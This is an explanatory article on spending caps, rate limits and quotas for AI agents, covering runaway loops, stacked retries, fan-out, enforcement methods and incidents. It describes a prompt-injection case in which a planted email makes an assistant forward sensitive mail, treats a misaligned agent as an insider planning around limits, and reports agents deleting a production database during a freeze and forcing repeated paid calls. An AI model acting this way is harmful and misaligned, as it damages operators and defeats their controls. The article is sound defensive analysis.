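# Spending caps, rate limits and quotas on AI agents: why they bound accidents better than adversaries

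## Spending caps, rate limits and quotas, and what is claimed for them

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that acts in steps by calling tools such as email, payment or a command line. Companies let agents answer customers, repair software and manage servers, often without a person checking each step. Operators, the people or firms that run an agent, commonly limit how much it may spend, how often it may call a tool and how many steps it may take. These are quantitative guards, limits on how much or how often an agent acts, and a program can enforce them without judging what an action is for.

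One view, which is roughly right, is that spending caps, rate limits and quotas contain accidents reliably but attacks badly. An agent stuck in a loop reaches the limit and stops. An agent that an outsider has tricked, or that pursues a harmful goal of its own, can do damage in a few actions without coming near the limit. However, some accidents take only one action, and some limits do hold against an attacker.

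### The agent cycle

Almost all agents run the same short cycle, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes in the documentation for its agent software. The model receives a request and a list of the tools it may use. It replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both. The program around the model runs those tools and returns the results to the model, which then replies again. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool calls. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes nearly the same loop, with an extra branch in which one agent hands the work to another.

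In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file. On the first turn, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. On the second, it reads the file and its tests. On the third, it edits the file and reruns the tests, which all pass. On the fourth, it gives a short report without calling a tool, so the run ends. A larger job, such as restructuring part of a program, can chain dozens of tool calls.

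The model decides when the work is finished, so nothing in the cycle guarantees that it will end. Anthropic warns that without limits an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time. The model also reads whatever a tool returns before choosing its next action. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a security design for agents that manage clusters of servers, points out that a line in a log file or a field in a support ticket can therefore redirect what the agent does next, and that an outsider may have written it.

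### Where the limits attach

The simplest guard is a step limit, which caps the number of turns an agent can take. In Anthropic's example, a limit of two turns would have stopped the agent after it read the files but before it changed anything. OpenAI's software raises an error and ends the run if the agent exceeds the maximum number of turns.

Anthropic's spending cap applies to the total cost of the model's responses, including those of any subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). Docker, whose software packages and runs other programs, offers a cap on money, working time or tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write, and that providers bill for). Docker's *Budget* explains that agents sharing a budget draw on a single pot because, if each helper had its own allowance, a run could multiply its spending by starting more helpers. Both companies' spending caps count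 what the operator pays for the model's computation, but not money that the agent sends through a payment tool. To limit those payments, the operator has to put a separate cap on the tool.

A rate limit caps actions per unit of time, and the service that receives the agent's calls often enforces it. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company may enforce an allowance of 60 requests per minute on its models as one request per second. A caller that exceeds the limit gets an error and can try again later, so a rate limit alone slows a run without ending it.

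A quota caps total actions or resources, usually over a period such as a day or a month, though the term is also used in other ways. Google Cloud has "allocation quotas", which limit how much of a resource a customer may hold, such as the number of virtual machines in a project. It also has "rate quotas", which are rate limits because they restrict how fast a customer may use a resource.

A hard limit blocks an agent's next action once the agent reaches it, while an alert only notifies someone. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a product that does both. The customer gets an email when spending passes 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget, and once estimated costs exceed 100%, Google also pauses the services for the rest of the budget period unless the customer lifts the cap. With the emails alone, an agent that malfunctions overnight would keep running until someone saw them and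 stopped it.

Even a hard limit allows a little overshoot, which is what an agent spends or does beyond the limit before enforcement takes effect. Anthropic's program can count the cost of a response only after the response arrives, so spending can exceed the cap by that cost, plus whatever helpers spend before they stop. Docker checks spending between turns, and a sample message in its documentation shows a run that stopped after using $0.0312 of an allowed $0.0300.

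### Why operators use them

A program enforces a quantitative guard by comparing two numbers. The operator does not have to judge whether an email was wise or a file deletion necessary, and the same cap fits a coding agent and an airline's booking assistant. Because the counting happens in the program around the model or at the service the model calls, the guard still works when the operator switches models or the model doesn't follow instructions. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, says that budgets, besides saving money, give "a mechanical point at which an agent must stop, escalate, or roll back". Its own budget covers tool calls, tokens, time and risk. The first three are plain counts, but risk is harder to budget because somebody has to decide how risky each action is before a program can add up the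 total.

The companies that offer these limits claim modest aims for them. Anthropic says its usage limits are meant to reduce "unintentional overspend" and to share capacity fairly among customers. Google Cloud offers its caps against "unexpected or runaway costs". These concerns are more about budgets than security, and they are real. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on limiting an agent's spending before it starts, cites an engineering organisation that used up its annual AI budget in four months.

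*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that quotas on tokens, running time and calls keep services available but lower the quality of the output and need careful tuning. A limit must be loose enough to let a long but legitimate job finish, but loosening it also lets an agent stuck in a loop run for longer.

### Rules about what an agent may do

The alternative is a qualitative guard, a rule about which actions, recipients or data are allowed, regardless of how many. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives examples for an airline's agent. A program checks that a ticket belongs to the customer asking before the agent can cancel it. Every tool except login stays blocked until the customer has logged in. Information about other passengers never reaches the agent.

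Writing such rules requires an understanding of the airline's business, which is less of an obstacle when the agent has a narrow job. Hong and colleagues reviewed the security and safety requirements in three test suites, for customer service, in-car assistants and medical records, and judged that ordinary program code could enforce 74% of them, mostly with simple checks. A language model generated the medical requirements, since that suite had none of its own. They consider a complete set of rules far harder to write for a general-purpose agent with a command line and internet access. Step limits and spending caps can be applied to such agents unchanged, which partly explains their appeal.

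Some rules mix the two kinds. Hong and colleagues mention a company policy that "refunds above $50 require approval". It contains a number, but it applies to one named kind of action. It also restricts the size of each refund but not the number of refunds, so an agent could still make a thousand refunds of $49 without approval.

### Malfunction, manipulation and misalignment

An agent with working tools can cause harm for three reasons, and the case for and against quantitative guards depends on distinguishing them.

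**Malfunction** is harm that nobody intends. Podala Narasimha lists "benign failure" alongside the capabilities of attackers, and uses the term for a model error, hallucination or feedback loop that produces harmful actions. In one threat from the same paper, an agent restarts a service to repair it, sees that the service is still unhealthy, and restarts it again. This is an accidental runaway, a malfunction in which an agent repeats or multiplies actions without an effective stopping condition. Other malfunctions involve no repetition. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a power grid and causes an outage by overloading a transmission line that it does not know needs maintenance.

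**Manipulation** means that an outsider steers the agent. The usual method is prompt injection, in which text planted in what the agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. OWASP, an open-source community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, describes a typical case in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. A personal assistant has access to a mailbox so that it can summarise incoming mail, but its mail tool can also send messages. An attacker's email tricks the assistant into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding what it finds. Podala Narasimha designs for the worst case, assuming that after a successful injection the attacker chooses every tool call and all its details.

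**Misalignment** means that the agent pursues a goal its operator does not want. Shah and colleagues define it as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. They use "knowingly" broadly, to cover biases the model absorbed in training as well as deliberate deception. Their second line of defense borrows from computer security and treats the system as an untrusted insider, like an employee with a valid key card and bad intentions.

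Shah and colleagues use a separate category, misuse, for a user who orders an AI system to do harm. For a spending cap, misuse is much the same problem as manipulation, because a person with a harmful purpose is choosing the actions. Shah and colleagues also warn that their categories overlap. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it.

Practitioners often prefer one set of controls for both accidents and attacks. OWASP's entry on excessive agency covers damaging actions regardless of what makes the model go wrong, and names hallucination and prompt injection as common triggers. Excessive agency ranks third in the later version of the list, which OWASP (2026) says draws on thousands of real incidents. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said at that version's release that security must assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled". But accidental failures and deliberate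 deception pose different problems for a control that works by counting spending or requests.

### Safety, security and the checksum

Engineers have long distinguished safety, which is protection against unintended harm, from security, which is protection against someone who means to cause it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies this distinction to AI and illustrates it with a message that Alice sends to Bob.

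Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice sends a checksum with it, a short number computed from the message by a fixed public formula. Bob applies the formula to what he receives and compares the result with the checksum. If noise has changed a few characters, the two numbers will almost certainly differ, and Bob will know that something went wrong. But if Eve intercepts the message and rewrites it, she can use the same formula to compute a new checksum for the forged text, and Bob's check will pass. To stop Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, a similar number whose computation also requires a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

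A checksum works against noise because noise doesn't adapt to it. On the view of quantitative guards set out above, a step limit works the same way. It stops a looping agent, but an attacker who knows about the limit plans around it. This comparison somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage, because Eve can get past a checksum with no effort, whereas someone who hijacks an agent limited to ten emails a day can still send only ten emails a day.

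Misalignment is hard to classify as either a safety or a security problem. Lin and colleagues file misaligned objectives under safety because no outside attacker is involved, while Shah and colleagues treat the misaligned system as the adversary. The second reading is more useful for a limit on quantity, where what matters is whether anything is choosing actions with a harmful end in view. An agent can do that without an outsider's help. Hong and colleagues observe that the $50 refund rule may count as a safety or a security requirement depending on the source of risk being considered. The wording of a spending cap likewise does not settle which it is.

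### The claim in four steps

With these terms in place, the claim about quantitative guards comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm from a malfunction grows with the number of actions the agent takes.
2. A hard limit bounds that number.
3. An adversary, whether an outsider who steers the agent or the agent itself, can do serious harm within the permitted number.
4. So the guard's reach ends where deliberate choice begins.

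The first premise fits loops well but other accidents less well, because some do their damage without many repetitions. *Bounded Loops* describes two recorded incidents. In one, an agent deleted a production database during a freeze on changes. In the other, an agent clearing a project's cache erased an entire drive.

Hardly anyone disputes the second premise in principle. The open questions are about engineering, including overshoot and what the limit covers. Docker's budget, for example, applies to a single session, so a new session starts with a full allowance, and its spending cap doesn't count models the program has no price for.

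The dispute over the third premise is about degree. OWASP lists rate limiting among the measures that will not prevent harmful actions but can reduce the damage, partly by giving the people monitoring an agent more time to notice. In the mailbox case, it recommends limiting the rate at which the agent can send mail to reduce what the attacker gets. How much that helps depends on how much harm each permitted action does. A single email is enough to leak a password, but the same limit makes it harder to send fraudulent messages to ten thousand customers.

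Of the four claims, the conclusion is the most open to challenge, because it is stronger than the claims before it. An adversary may be able to do serious harm within a limit but still less than it could do without one. Podala Narasimha includes rate limits and budget caps in a design whose first principle is that every control must hold even when an attacker fully controls the agent.

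## Runaway agents caused by loops, retries and fan-out

Accidental runaways tend to start with something minor, such as an empty reply, a tool that fails or a job that an agent splits among helpers. They become expensive because the program around the model responds with more work. Of all malfunctions, these are the most likely to do harm in proportion to the number of actions, and they mostly do, though in some runaways the cost grows faster than the number of actions.

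### Loops that only the model can end

If a program leaves it to the model to end a run and sets no limit of its own, it will keep searching for as long as the model requests searches. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) documents an example in Bisheng, an open-source project. Bisheng's code calls a model and checks why the model stopped writing. If the model stopped to request a web search, the code adds the request to the conversation and calls the model again. Only the model's output can end this loop, because the code sets no maximum number of searches and no time limit.

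Another example is a virtual assistant that the chipmaker NVIDIA published as a blueprint for developers. When the model returns an empty reply, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tries again, without counting the attempts. One reminder may well be enough, but if something in the conversation makes the model return nothing every time, the program will keep adding reminders and its operator will keep paying for replies.

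Hou and colleagues call such a failure an infinite agentic loop, which they define as a path that feeds an agent's results back into its next step and, without an effective limit, repeatedly triggers costly actions or keeps enlarging what the agent stores. The loop could end on any turn, so "infinite" is a loose term.

The limit also has to cover the whole loop. Suppose one agent writes a report in at most ten turns and another evaluates it. Each time the evaluator rejects the report, the writer gets ten more turns, so the two can continue forever without the writer exceeding its limit. A cap on their combined turns would stop them, whatever caused the disagreement. If the pair would otherwise have run for 5,000 turns, a cap of 50 would prevent 99% of them.

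### Searching published code for unbounded loops

To find out whether developers publish agents with such loops, Hou and colleagues collected 6,549 Python projects from GitHub that used at least one of eight common toolkits for building agents. They left out tutorials and isolated examples. They then wrote a program, IAL-Scan, that examines an agent's code without running it.

IAL-Scan first translates each project into a common list of parts, including model calls, tool calls, loops, limits and the places where the program stores text for later turns. It links these parts into a graph showing which can lead to which, then searches it for cycles. It drops cycles that an agent cannot reach or that do nothing costly. For each remaining cycle, it checks whether a limit covers the whole path. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a limit.

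This left 340 suspicious cycles. A language model narrowed them to 74, and two of the researchers examined each one by hand. They confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six cycles had a working limit, but in a place where IAL-Scan could not recognise it, such as a toolkit's default maximum of three rounds.

Of the 68 failures, 17 were unlimited retries, 16 were repeated tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no turn limit. In 65 of the 68, the researchers judged that the loop could run up the operator's bill and tie up the model service, and both harms grow with each repetition.

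Hou and colleagues confirmed unbounded paths in the code of the 47 projects, about 0.7% of those searched. They did not observe agents getting stuck in these paths, so the figure doesn't measure how many agents run away. A loop like the one in NVIDIA's assistant could work for years if the model never returned several empty replies in a row. Some operators may also have a spending cap on their account with the model provider, which would not appear in the project's code. But IAL-Scan misses some loops, and the researchers found seven more when they checked the alerts from two cruder methods.

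All 68 failures lacked an effective limit, although the main toolkits offer one. Developers leave the limit out, set it badly or attach it to the wrong part of the program. A step limit directly addresses these loops and often takes one line of code.

### Retries inside retries

Programmers build retries into almost everything because trying again is a sensible response to a brief network fault. Retrying works less well when the fault is permanent. LiteRAG, another project in which Hou and colleagues confirmed a failure, prompts a model for a plan and tries to parse the answer. If the answer is malformed, the program discards the error and prompts the model again, with no limit on attempts.

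Retries can multiply even when every part of a system limits its own retries. Suppose an agent looks up an order through a tool, and the tool uses a software library to contact a database that is down. The library tries the database four times, then reports a failure to the tool. The tool calls the library four times before reporting a failure to the agent's program, and the program calls the tool four times. One lookup has now produced 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to the database.

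*k* layers with *r* attempts each produce up to *r* to the power *k* calls. With four attempts per layer, a fourth layer would raise the total to 256. The model can become that fourth layer, because it receives the error message and may try the lookup again.

Each layer in this example stays within its own limit of four, but none has access to the others' call counts. A cap of ten calls per lookup, enforced at the database, would block 54 of the 64. It would also help the database recover if the original fault was overload, since retries from many agents can otherwise keep it overloaded.

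Stacked retries eventually end, unlike an unbounded loop. They cost the most when each attempt is expensive or when thousands of users trigger them at once.

### Helpers that start helpers

Fan-out occurs when an agent divides a large job among subagents, which may divide their shares again. If every agent starts *b* subagents, and this continues for *k* generations, the total number of agents is 1 + *b* + *b*² + ... + *b*ᵏ. With three subagents each, four generations produce a total of 121 agents, and five produce 364.

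A step limit on each agent does little to contain this growth. If each may take 20 steps, the 121 agents can take 2,420 between them, and the 364 can take 7,280. The operator needs either a limit that all the agents share, like Docker's single pot, or a maximum number of generations, which stops the growth before the helpers have spent anything.

Agents can also pass a task back and forth without creating new ones, as in the unbounded conversations that Hou and colleagues found. A chat between two agents may have no natural end if each answers every message from the other, even those that are only polite.

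Fan-out is harder to interrupt than a simple loop because the helpers can work at the same time. A person who notices the problem after ten minutes may find hundreds of them running. The helpers can also all read the same remaining balance before any of them has spent it, and then each spend it.

### Transcripts that grow with every step

Each time an agent calls its model, the program usually sends the conversation so far, including earlier tool results. Later steps therefore cost more than earlier ones. Let *c* be the number of tokens in the instructions and the original request, and *d* the number that each step adds. The first call sends *c* tokens, the second *c* + *d*, the third *c* + 2*d*, and so on. Over *n* steps, the total is:

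tokens = *n*·*c* + *d*·*n*(*n* − 1)/2

With *c* = 10,000 and *d* = 1,000, the totals are as follows.

| Steps | Tokens sent in total | Average per step |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 145,000 | 14,500 |
| 50 | 1,725,000 | 34,500 |
| 100 | 5,950,000 | 59,500 |
| 200 | 21,900,000 | 109,500 |

For 100 steps, the first part of the formula gives 1 million tokens and the second gives 4.95 million. The final call sends only 109,000 tokens, so nearly all of the 5.95 million is text the program had already sent. The second part grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the run to 200 steps multiplies the total by almost four.

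In this example, stopping at 50 steps instead of 100 avoids 71% of the tokens. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, which lowers the bill, but each step still costs more as the transcript gets longer. Models have a maximum input length, so a program must eventually shorten the transcript or stop.

The formula assumes each step adds about the same amount of text. One unexpectedly large tool result breaks that assumption, and the agent includes that result in every later call. A cap on tokens or money then protects the operator better than a cap on steps.

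### Overruns that users reported

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects for overruns and cataloged 110 entries from 2023 to April 2026. Of these, 63 are confirmed overruns, each with a quoted report. In another 28, a maintainer acknowledged that a budget feature was missing or broken. The rest are 14 requests for such features and five borderline cases.

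Retry loops are the most common mechanism, with 27 entries. Poor visibility of costs accounts for 22, growing transcripts and other inflated inputs for 13, and fan-out for 11. In 12 entries, the main problem was that the software had no budget feature. These counts cover all 110 entries, not just the 63 confirmed overruns. They are also rough, because two people who assigned the mechanisms independently agreed only moderately (0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They agreed much more closely on what type of report each entry was (0.84).

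The largest recorded loss, reported by a single user, was about $2,150. Another user lost $235 in four days, or about $59 a day, when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got into a loop while compacting (shortening) its transcript. A cap of $20 a day would have limited the loss to roughly $80, but a cap of $2,000 a month would never have stopped the loop, because a full month at the loop's rate costs only about $1,760. A slow runaway can look like ordinary use for a long time, so a cap set far above ordinary use may never stop it.

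Some entries fit the premise less well because the excess came from very few actions. In one, a single image stored as text made the model's input overflow 31-fold. In another, a component that observed the agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens in one call. A step limit would have counted each of these as one step, but a token cap would have blocked them if the program checked it before each call.

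Khan claims only that overruns recur across independently built projects, not that they are frequent. The projects entered the catalog partly because they had a budget option or because a user had complained about runaway spending. Khan then searched their trackers for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". Such a search can't show how many runs ended normally, and it leaves out closed products, whose users have no public tracker. As a check, Khan examined 20 popular projects chosen without these search terms and found candidate problems in 12. This makes the pattern harder to dismiss as a product of the search, but the result is still a count of projects with at least one complaint, not a rate of failure per run.

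The catalog is also weak evidence of how well caps work. Khan found no case in which something prevented the overrun before any user had paid for it, but a user whose agent stopped at a $5 cap has little reason to file a complaint about overspending.

A limit that is too large for the task can still let a loop waste a lot of credits. In a post headed *URGENT* on Google's developer forum, a user reported that Antigravity, Google's coding agent, had four times entered a loop of auditing, fixing and failing, and had used up the entire monthly quota of credits without producing working code. This is one person's unverified account, but if it is right, the quota prevented an unlimited bill, yet the user still lost all of it to one small update. A separate cap on each task would have preserved most of the month's credits.

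### The accounting agent

An unnamed global financial-services company suffered a larger loss. Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) retells the case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy, Mandiant. The company had assigned an agent to resolve anomalies in its accounts and allowed it to read and change internal billing databases.

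*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026), a news story on Mandiant's report, describes an agent that caused damage without being attacked, although most of the report concerns attackers. The agent came across a corrupted null value and called a formatting tool to repair the record. When the tool failed, the agent kept trying to force a correction instead of stopping or asking a person for help. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

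These figures work out to an average of about $3.30 per call and at least four calls a second. At that pace, a hard cap of $500 would have stopped the agent after roughly 150 calls, or within about 40 seconds, and saved 99% of the money. A rate limit alone would have slowed the spending but not stopped it. At the 60 requests a minute that Anthropic uses as an example, the agent could still have made 3,600 calls in an hour, at a cost of about $12,000.

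Churchill argues that a dashboard or spending alert would not have helped, because the run was over before anyone would have acted on it. That is a little too strong, since an alert in the first minute might have reached someone on duty who could have stopped the agent.

It is less clear whether a cap would have prevented the disrupted transactions. If they failed because thousands of calls overloaded the databases, stopping the agent after 150 calls would probably have prevented most of the disruption. But if the agent wrote a wrong value into a live record on its third attempt, the cap would have come too late. Churchill recommends letting such an agent only propose corrections, which a person or a second check then applies. This qualitative guard would have protected the records however many times the agent tried.

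### Knight Capital

Runaways of this type are older than language models. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty automated trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the sequence of events in a 2013 order against the firm.

Knight's system split large customer orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders that it sent to the market. It still contained Power Peg, a trading function the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally relied on a counter of shares already traded, so that it would stop once it had filled the parent order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

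In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Because its counter was missing, it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

The system was handling only 212 parent orders from customers, but it sent millions of child orders and made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight bought about $3.5 billion more stock than it intended in some companies and sold about $3.15 billion more than it intended in others.

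Before trading began, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff did not act on them. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and increased the losses.

Knight even had a limit that could have served as a cap. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit on its total positions, but the firm had not connected the account to any automatic control that would block further orders. The positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. If the loss had been proportional to position size, enforcing the limit would have reduced it from $460 million to around $140,000. This estimate is crude, because prices moved as Knight traded and even a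 well-built control might have overshot at that speed. An overshoot of a hundred times the limit would still have avoided about 97% of the loss.

Knight's program was ordinary code with fixed rules, so no model was confused or had to judge when a task was finished. But like the agents above, the program kept acting after its stopping condition no longer worked. A limit on the firm's total position would have contained the fault even if nobody knew Power Peg still existed.

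### A large bill from a few actions

The number of actions an agent takes is a poor guide to its spending when one action can start a service that keeps charging. In May 2026, an operator asked an agent to scan DN42, a network run by hobbyists. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent rented five large servers from Amazon's cloud service for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have handled. The bill reached $6,531 within 24 hours. Amazon later reduced it to $1,894.

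An agent can rent five servers in a few tool calls, so a step limit high enough to allow useful work would not have prevented this. A quota on the number or size of servers could have, by blocking the request before any charges began.

A spending cap would have helped only if it had used current figures. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud logs a server's start within minutes, but the cost appears in billing data about a day later. A cap that relied on billing data might not have taken effect until the agent had run up the whole $6,531, which took 24 hours.

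## How a limit is enforced and when it stops a runaway

To stop a runaway, the program enforcing a limit must check an up-to-date count of what the agent has done before allowing the next action. Counting actions is easier than counting money spent.

### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket. Its tokens are permits, not the tokens of text that models read and write. The bucket holds at most *b* permits and gains *r* per second. Each action uses one permit. When the bucket is empty, the next action waits or fails.

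In any window of *t* seconds, the agent can therefore take at most this many actions:

actions ≤ *b* + *r*·*t*

The bucket holds at most *b* permits at the start of a window and gains at most *r*·*t* during it, so an agent can use at most *b* + *r*·*t* permits in that window. With *b* = 100 and *r* = 1 per second, it can take up to 3,700 actions in an hour, including an initial burst of 100.

A simpler method counts actions and resets the count every hour, but it allows much larger bursts. Under a limit of 3,600 an hour, an agent could take 3,600 actions in the last minute before the reset and another 3,600 in the first minute after it. The token bucket above would allow only 220 in those two minutes.

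Because the bound grows with *t*, the agent above could take 86,500 actions in a day. But if *r* is zero, the agent can never take more than *b* actions, so the bucket is a hard cap. A bucket can also hold money. If it has a capacity of $20 and refills at $1 an hour, an agent can spend at most $44 in a day, provided the program deducts the right amount before each action.

### Reserving the cost before a call

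Token buckets suit resources whose use is known when a request arrives. But as Khan points out, a model provider calculates the price of a call afterwards, from the length of the input and the reply. A spending cap can handle this in two ways.

One way to enforce a spending cap is to add up costs after each reply, which allows the small overshoot seen in Anthropic's and Docker's caps. An agent that has spent $0.97 of a $1.00 cap can still make a call that costs $0.05.

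The other is to reserve the money first. Before the call, the program estimates the most the call could cost from the length of the input and the longest reply the request permits. If that amount exceeds the remaining budget, the program refuses the call. Otherwise it sets the amount aside, makes the call and returns whatever is unused to the budget. With $0.03 left and a possible cost of $0.05, the program would refuse the call, and the total spent would stay at $0.97.

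Reservation keeps this inequality true at every moment:

money spent + money set aside ≤ cap

The program reserves money for a call only if the amount fits under the cap, and the finished call either spends that money or returns it. The cap therefore holds as long as no call costs more than its reservation.

Khan compared the two methods on an agent stuck in a retry loop, with a cap of $0.02 and 30 runs per setup. Three setups limited only the number of steps or turns, and two added up the cost after each call. All five exceeded the cap in every run, while Khan's own program, which reserves money before each call, never did.

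Step limits are not meant to limit spending, so the comparison puts them at a disadvantage, but it shows the risk of using one as a spending cap. In a related test with a cap of about half a cent, overshoot under step limits reached 1,395% of the cap with a model that wrote long replies. The 30 runs in each setup were nearly identical because Khan had turned off the randomness in the model's replies, so they are closer to one demonstration than to 30 independent trials. Better evidence comes from 160 further runs at four levels of randomness, in which reservation never let the agent exceed the cap.

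Reserving money before each call can stop an agent too early if the estimate is too high. Khan's default estimate set aside 6.2 times the actual cost on average. In a trial with a $0.05 cap, the agent completed 22 of 40 tasks before the program refused the rest, with $0.0404 spent. Less than a cent remained, and the program was setting aside about a cent for each call, even though the average call had cost less than $0.002. Having the provider count the input first brings the estimate close to the real cost, but adds roughly one to two seconds to each call. An unused cent hardly matters under a $500 cap, but overestimates are a bigger problem when the cap is close to the price of a single call, or when many calls run at once and each ties up money.

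### Several agents on one budget

Khan also tested a budget shared by three helper agents that called a model at the same time. Each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, and the program estimated that it could cost up to 31. The table gives amounts in thousandths of a cent.

| How the helpers shared the budget | Budget | Helpers allowed to run | Total spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
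| One counter, unsynchronized | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| One counter, with a lock and reservation | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Split into three equal parts | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Split into three equal parts | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

In the unsynchronized version, the program checked the balance before each call but recorded the cost only afterwards. While the first helper waited for its reply, the balance was still 60, so the other two passed the same check. A lock prevents this by making the check and the reservation a single step that no other helper can interrupt. Another locked version, written in a different programming language, also stayed within budget in all 30 runs, although Khan tested it with a much shorter prompt.

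Both safe versions blocked helpers that the budget could have covered. The lock blocked two helpers although the budget had room for one of them, and splitting the budget of 60 gave each helper 20, too little for any to start. With the unsynchronized counter, the helpers exceeded the budget by only 15%, and they would have stayed within a budget of 69 or more. But the excess grows with the number of helpers that pass the check together.

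A single agent that makes one call at a time needs none of this. In Khan's test, a four-line counter using the same cost estimates kept such an agent within its cap in all 30 runs.

Microsoft found a similar bug while building TokenOps, a system that limits what each agent run may spend. Its test run had a $2 budget and used two agents in separate processes. Each process kept its own count from zero, so together the agents could spend $4, yet the system passed every test. The engineers fixed this with one shared ledger. Reading the ledger before every call adds a network delay, so by default TokenOps reads a local copy and updates the shared total just after the call. As a result, several agents can again briefly rely on the same unspent balance. Operators who cannot accept that risk can choose the strict check, which reads the shared ledger before every call.

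### When the estimate is too low

Reservation works only if the estimate is high enough, which is difficult to ensure with reasoning models. These models write long working notes before they answer, and providers charge for these hidden tokens, which can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible reply. The usual limit on reply length does not cover them, so a program that reserves only for the visible reply may set aside far too little.

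For such models, Khan recommends using the provider's limit on reasoning as the main control and reservation as a second layer. If the provider allows at most 1,024 reasoning tokens and charges $15 per million, reasoning adds at most about 1.5 cents to a call, and the program can include that amount in its reservation.

Reservation also depends on providers and software reporting usage correctly, because the program uses the reported cost to decide how much money to return to the budget. Khan cites four bug reports of missing or wrong usage figures, and simulated the effect over 1,000 sessions at a time. When reported usage was half the true amount, 666 sessions exceeded the cap, and the average excess was 13.9%. When it was a fifth, every session exceeded the cap, by 138% on average. Checking the count against the real bill after every three calls reduced the second case to 593 sessions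 and an average excess of 23%.

An operator who distrusts the provider's reports can count the full amount of every reservation as spent. The cap then holds even if those reports are wrong, but with estimates as loose as Khan's default, the budget might run out after a sixth of the work.

### Overshoot when the count is late

Many caps don't check each call at all. They rely on usage or billing data that arrives later, and the agent keeps spending in the meantime. The overshoot is roughly:

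overshoot ≈ spending rate × delay + cost of calls in progress

Google's spending caps on the Gemini API take effect after a delay of about ten minutes, and customers pay for any overrun in that time, according to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer whose charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes. At that rate, a ten-minute delay would let charges exceed the cap by $100.

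The table applies the same calculation to three runaways from the previous section, ignoring calls in progress and assuming each kept spending at its average rate.

| Runaway | Average rate | Overshoot after 1 second | After 10 minutes | After 12 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code's compaction loop | $59 a day | under $0.01 | $0.41 | $30 |
| DN42 scan | $6,531 a day | $0.08 | $45 | $3,266 |
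| Accounting agent | $50,000 an hour | $14 | $8,333 | $600,000 |

A cap that works from half-day-old data is therefore good enough for the compaction loop but useless for the accounting agent. Even with only a ten-minute delay, a $500 cap would have let the accounting agent spend almost $9,000. A delay does less harm when overspending is slow. An engineer named Hsu describes how an ordinary budget alarm caught surcharges on a group of cloud servers at about $29, after written cleanup rules had failed.

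Calls in progress matter most with fan-out, when an agent runs many helpers at once. If 200 helpers are each waiting for a reply that costs $0.50, stopping all new calls still leaves $100 to pay. Google Cloud lets such requests finish and charges for them. It also suggests setting the cap slightly below the amount the customer can afford. That works when the overshoot is small, but with a ten-minute delay the accounting agent's overshoot was many times $500, so no cap setting would have kept its spending to $500.

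### Delays and hard limits at the cloud providers

Hard limits are only now becoming common at the large cloud providers. The established budgeting tool at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gets new data up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. AWS warns that costs may pass the threshold before the customer is notified, and may keep rising afterwards. A customer can set the budget to trigger an automatic action, such as removing permission to create more resources, but the trigger depends on the same delayed data.

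Counting more often costs money. According to Snowflake's *Cost management* (2025), the data-storage company's customers can have their budgets updated every hour, but they pay for the extra computing this uses.

On 16 September 2026, AWS announced a stricter product that pauses a project and stops its resources when the project reaches its monthly spend limit. An optional setting can also block new launches as spending approaches the limit. AWS has so far released the product to a limited number of customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent* that on 1 December AWS also announced spending caps for Bedrock, its service for running AI models.

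The spend caps that Google Cloud launched in July 2026 use estimated costs, which Google can calculate faster than the final bill. Each cap covers one service in one project, and only four services are eligible, two for AI models and two for running customers' programs. The caps do not stop servers or storage that a customer has already rented.

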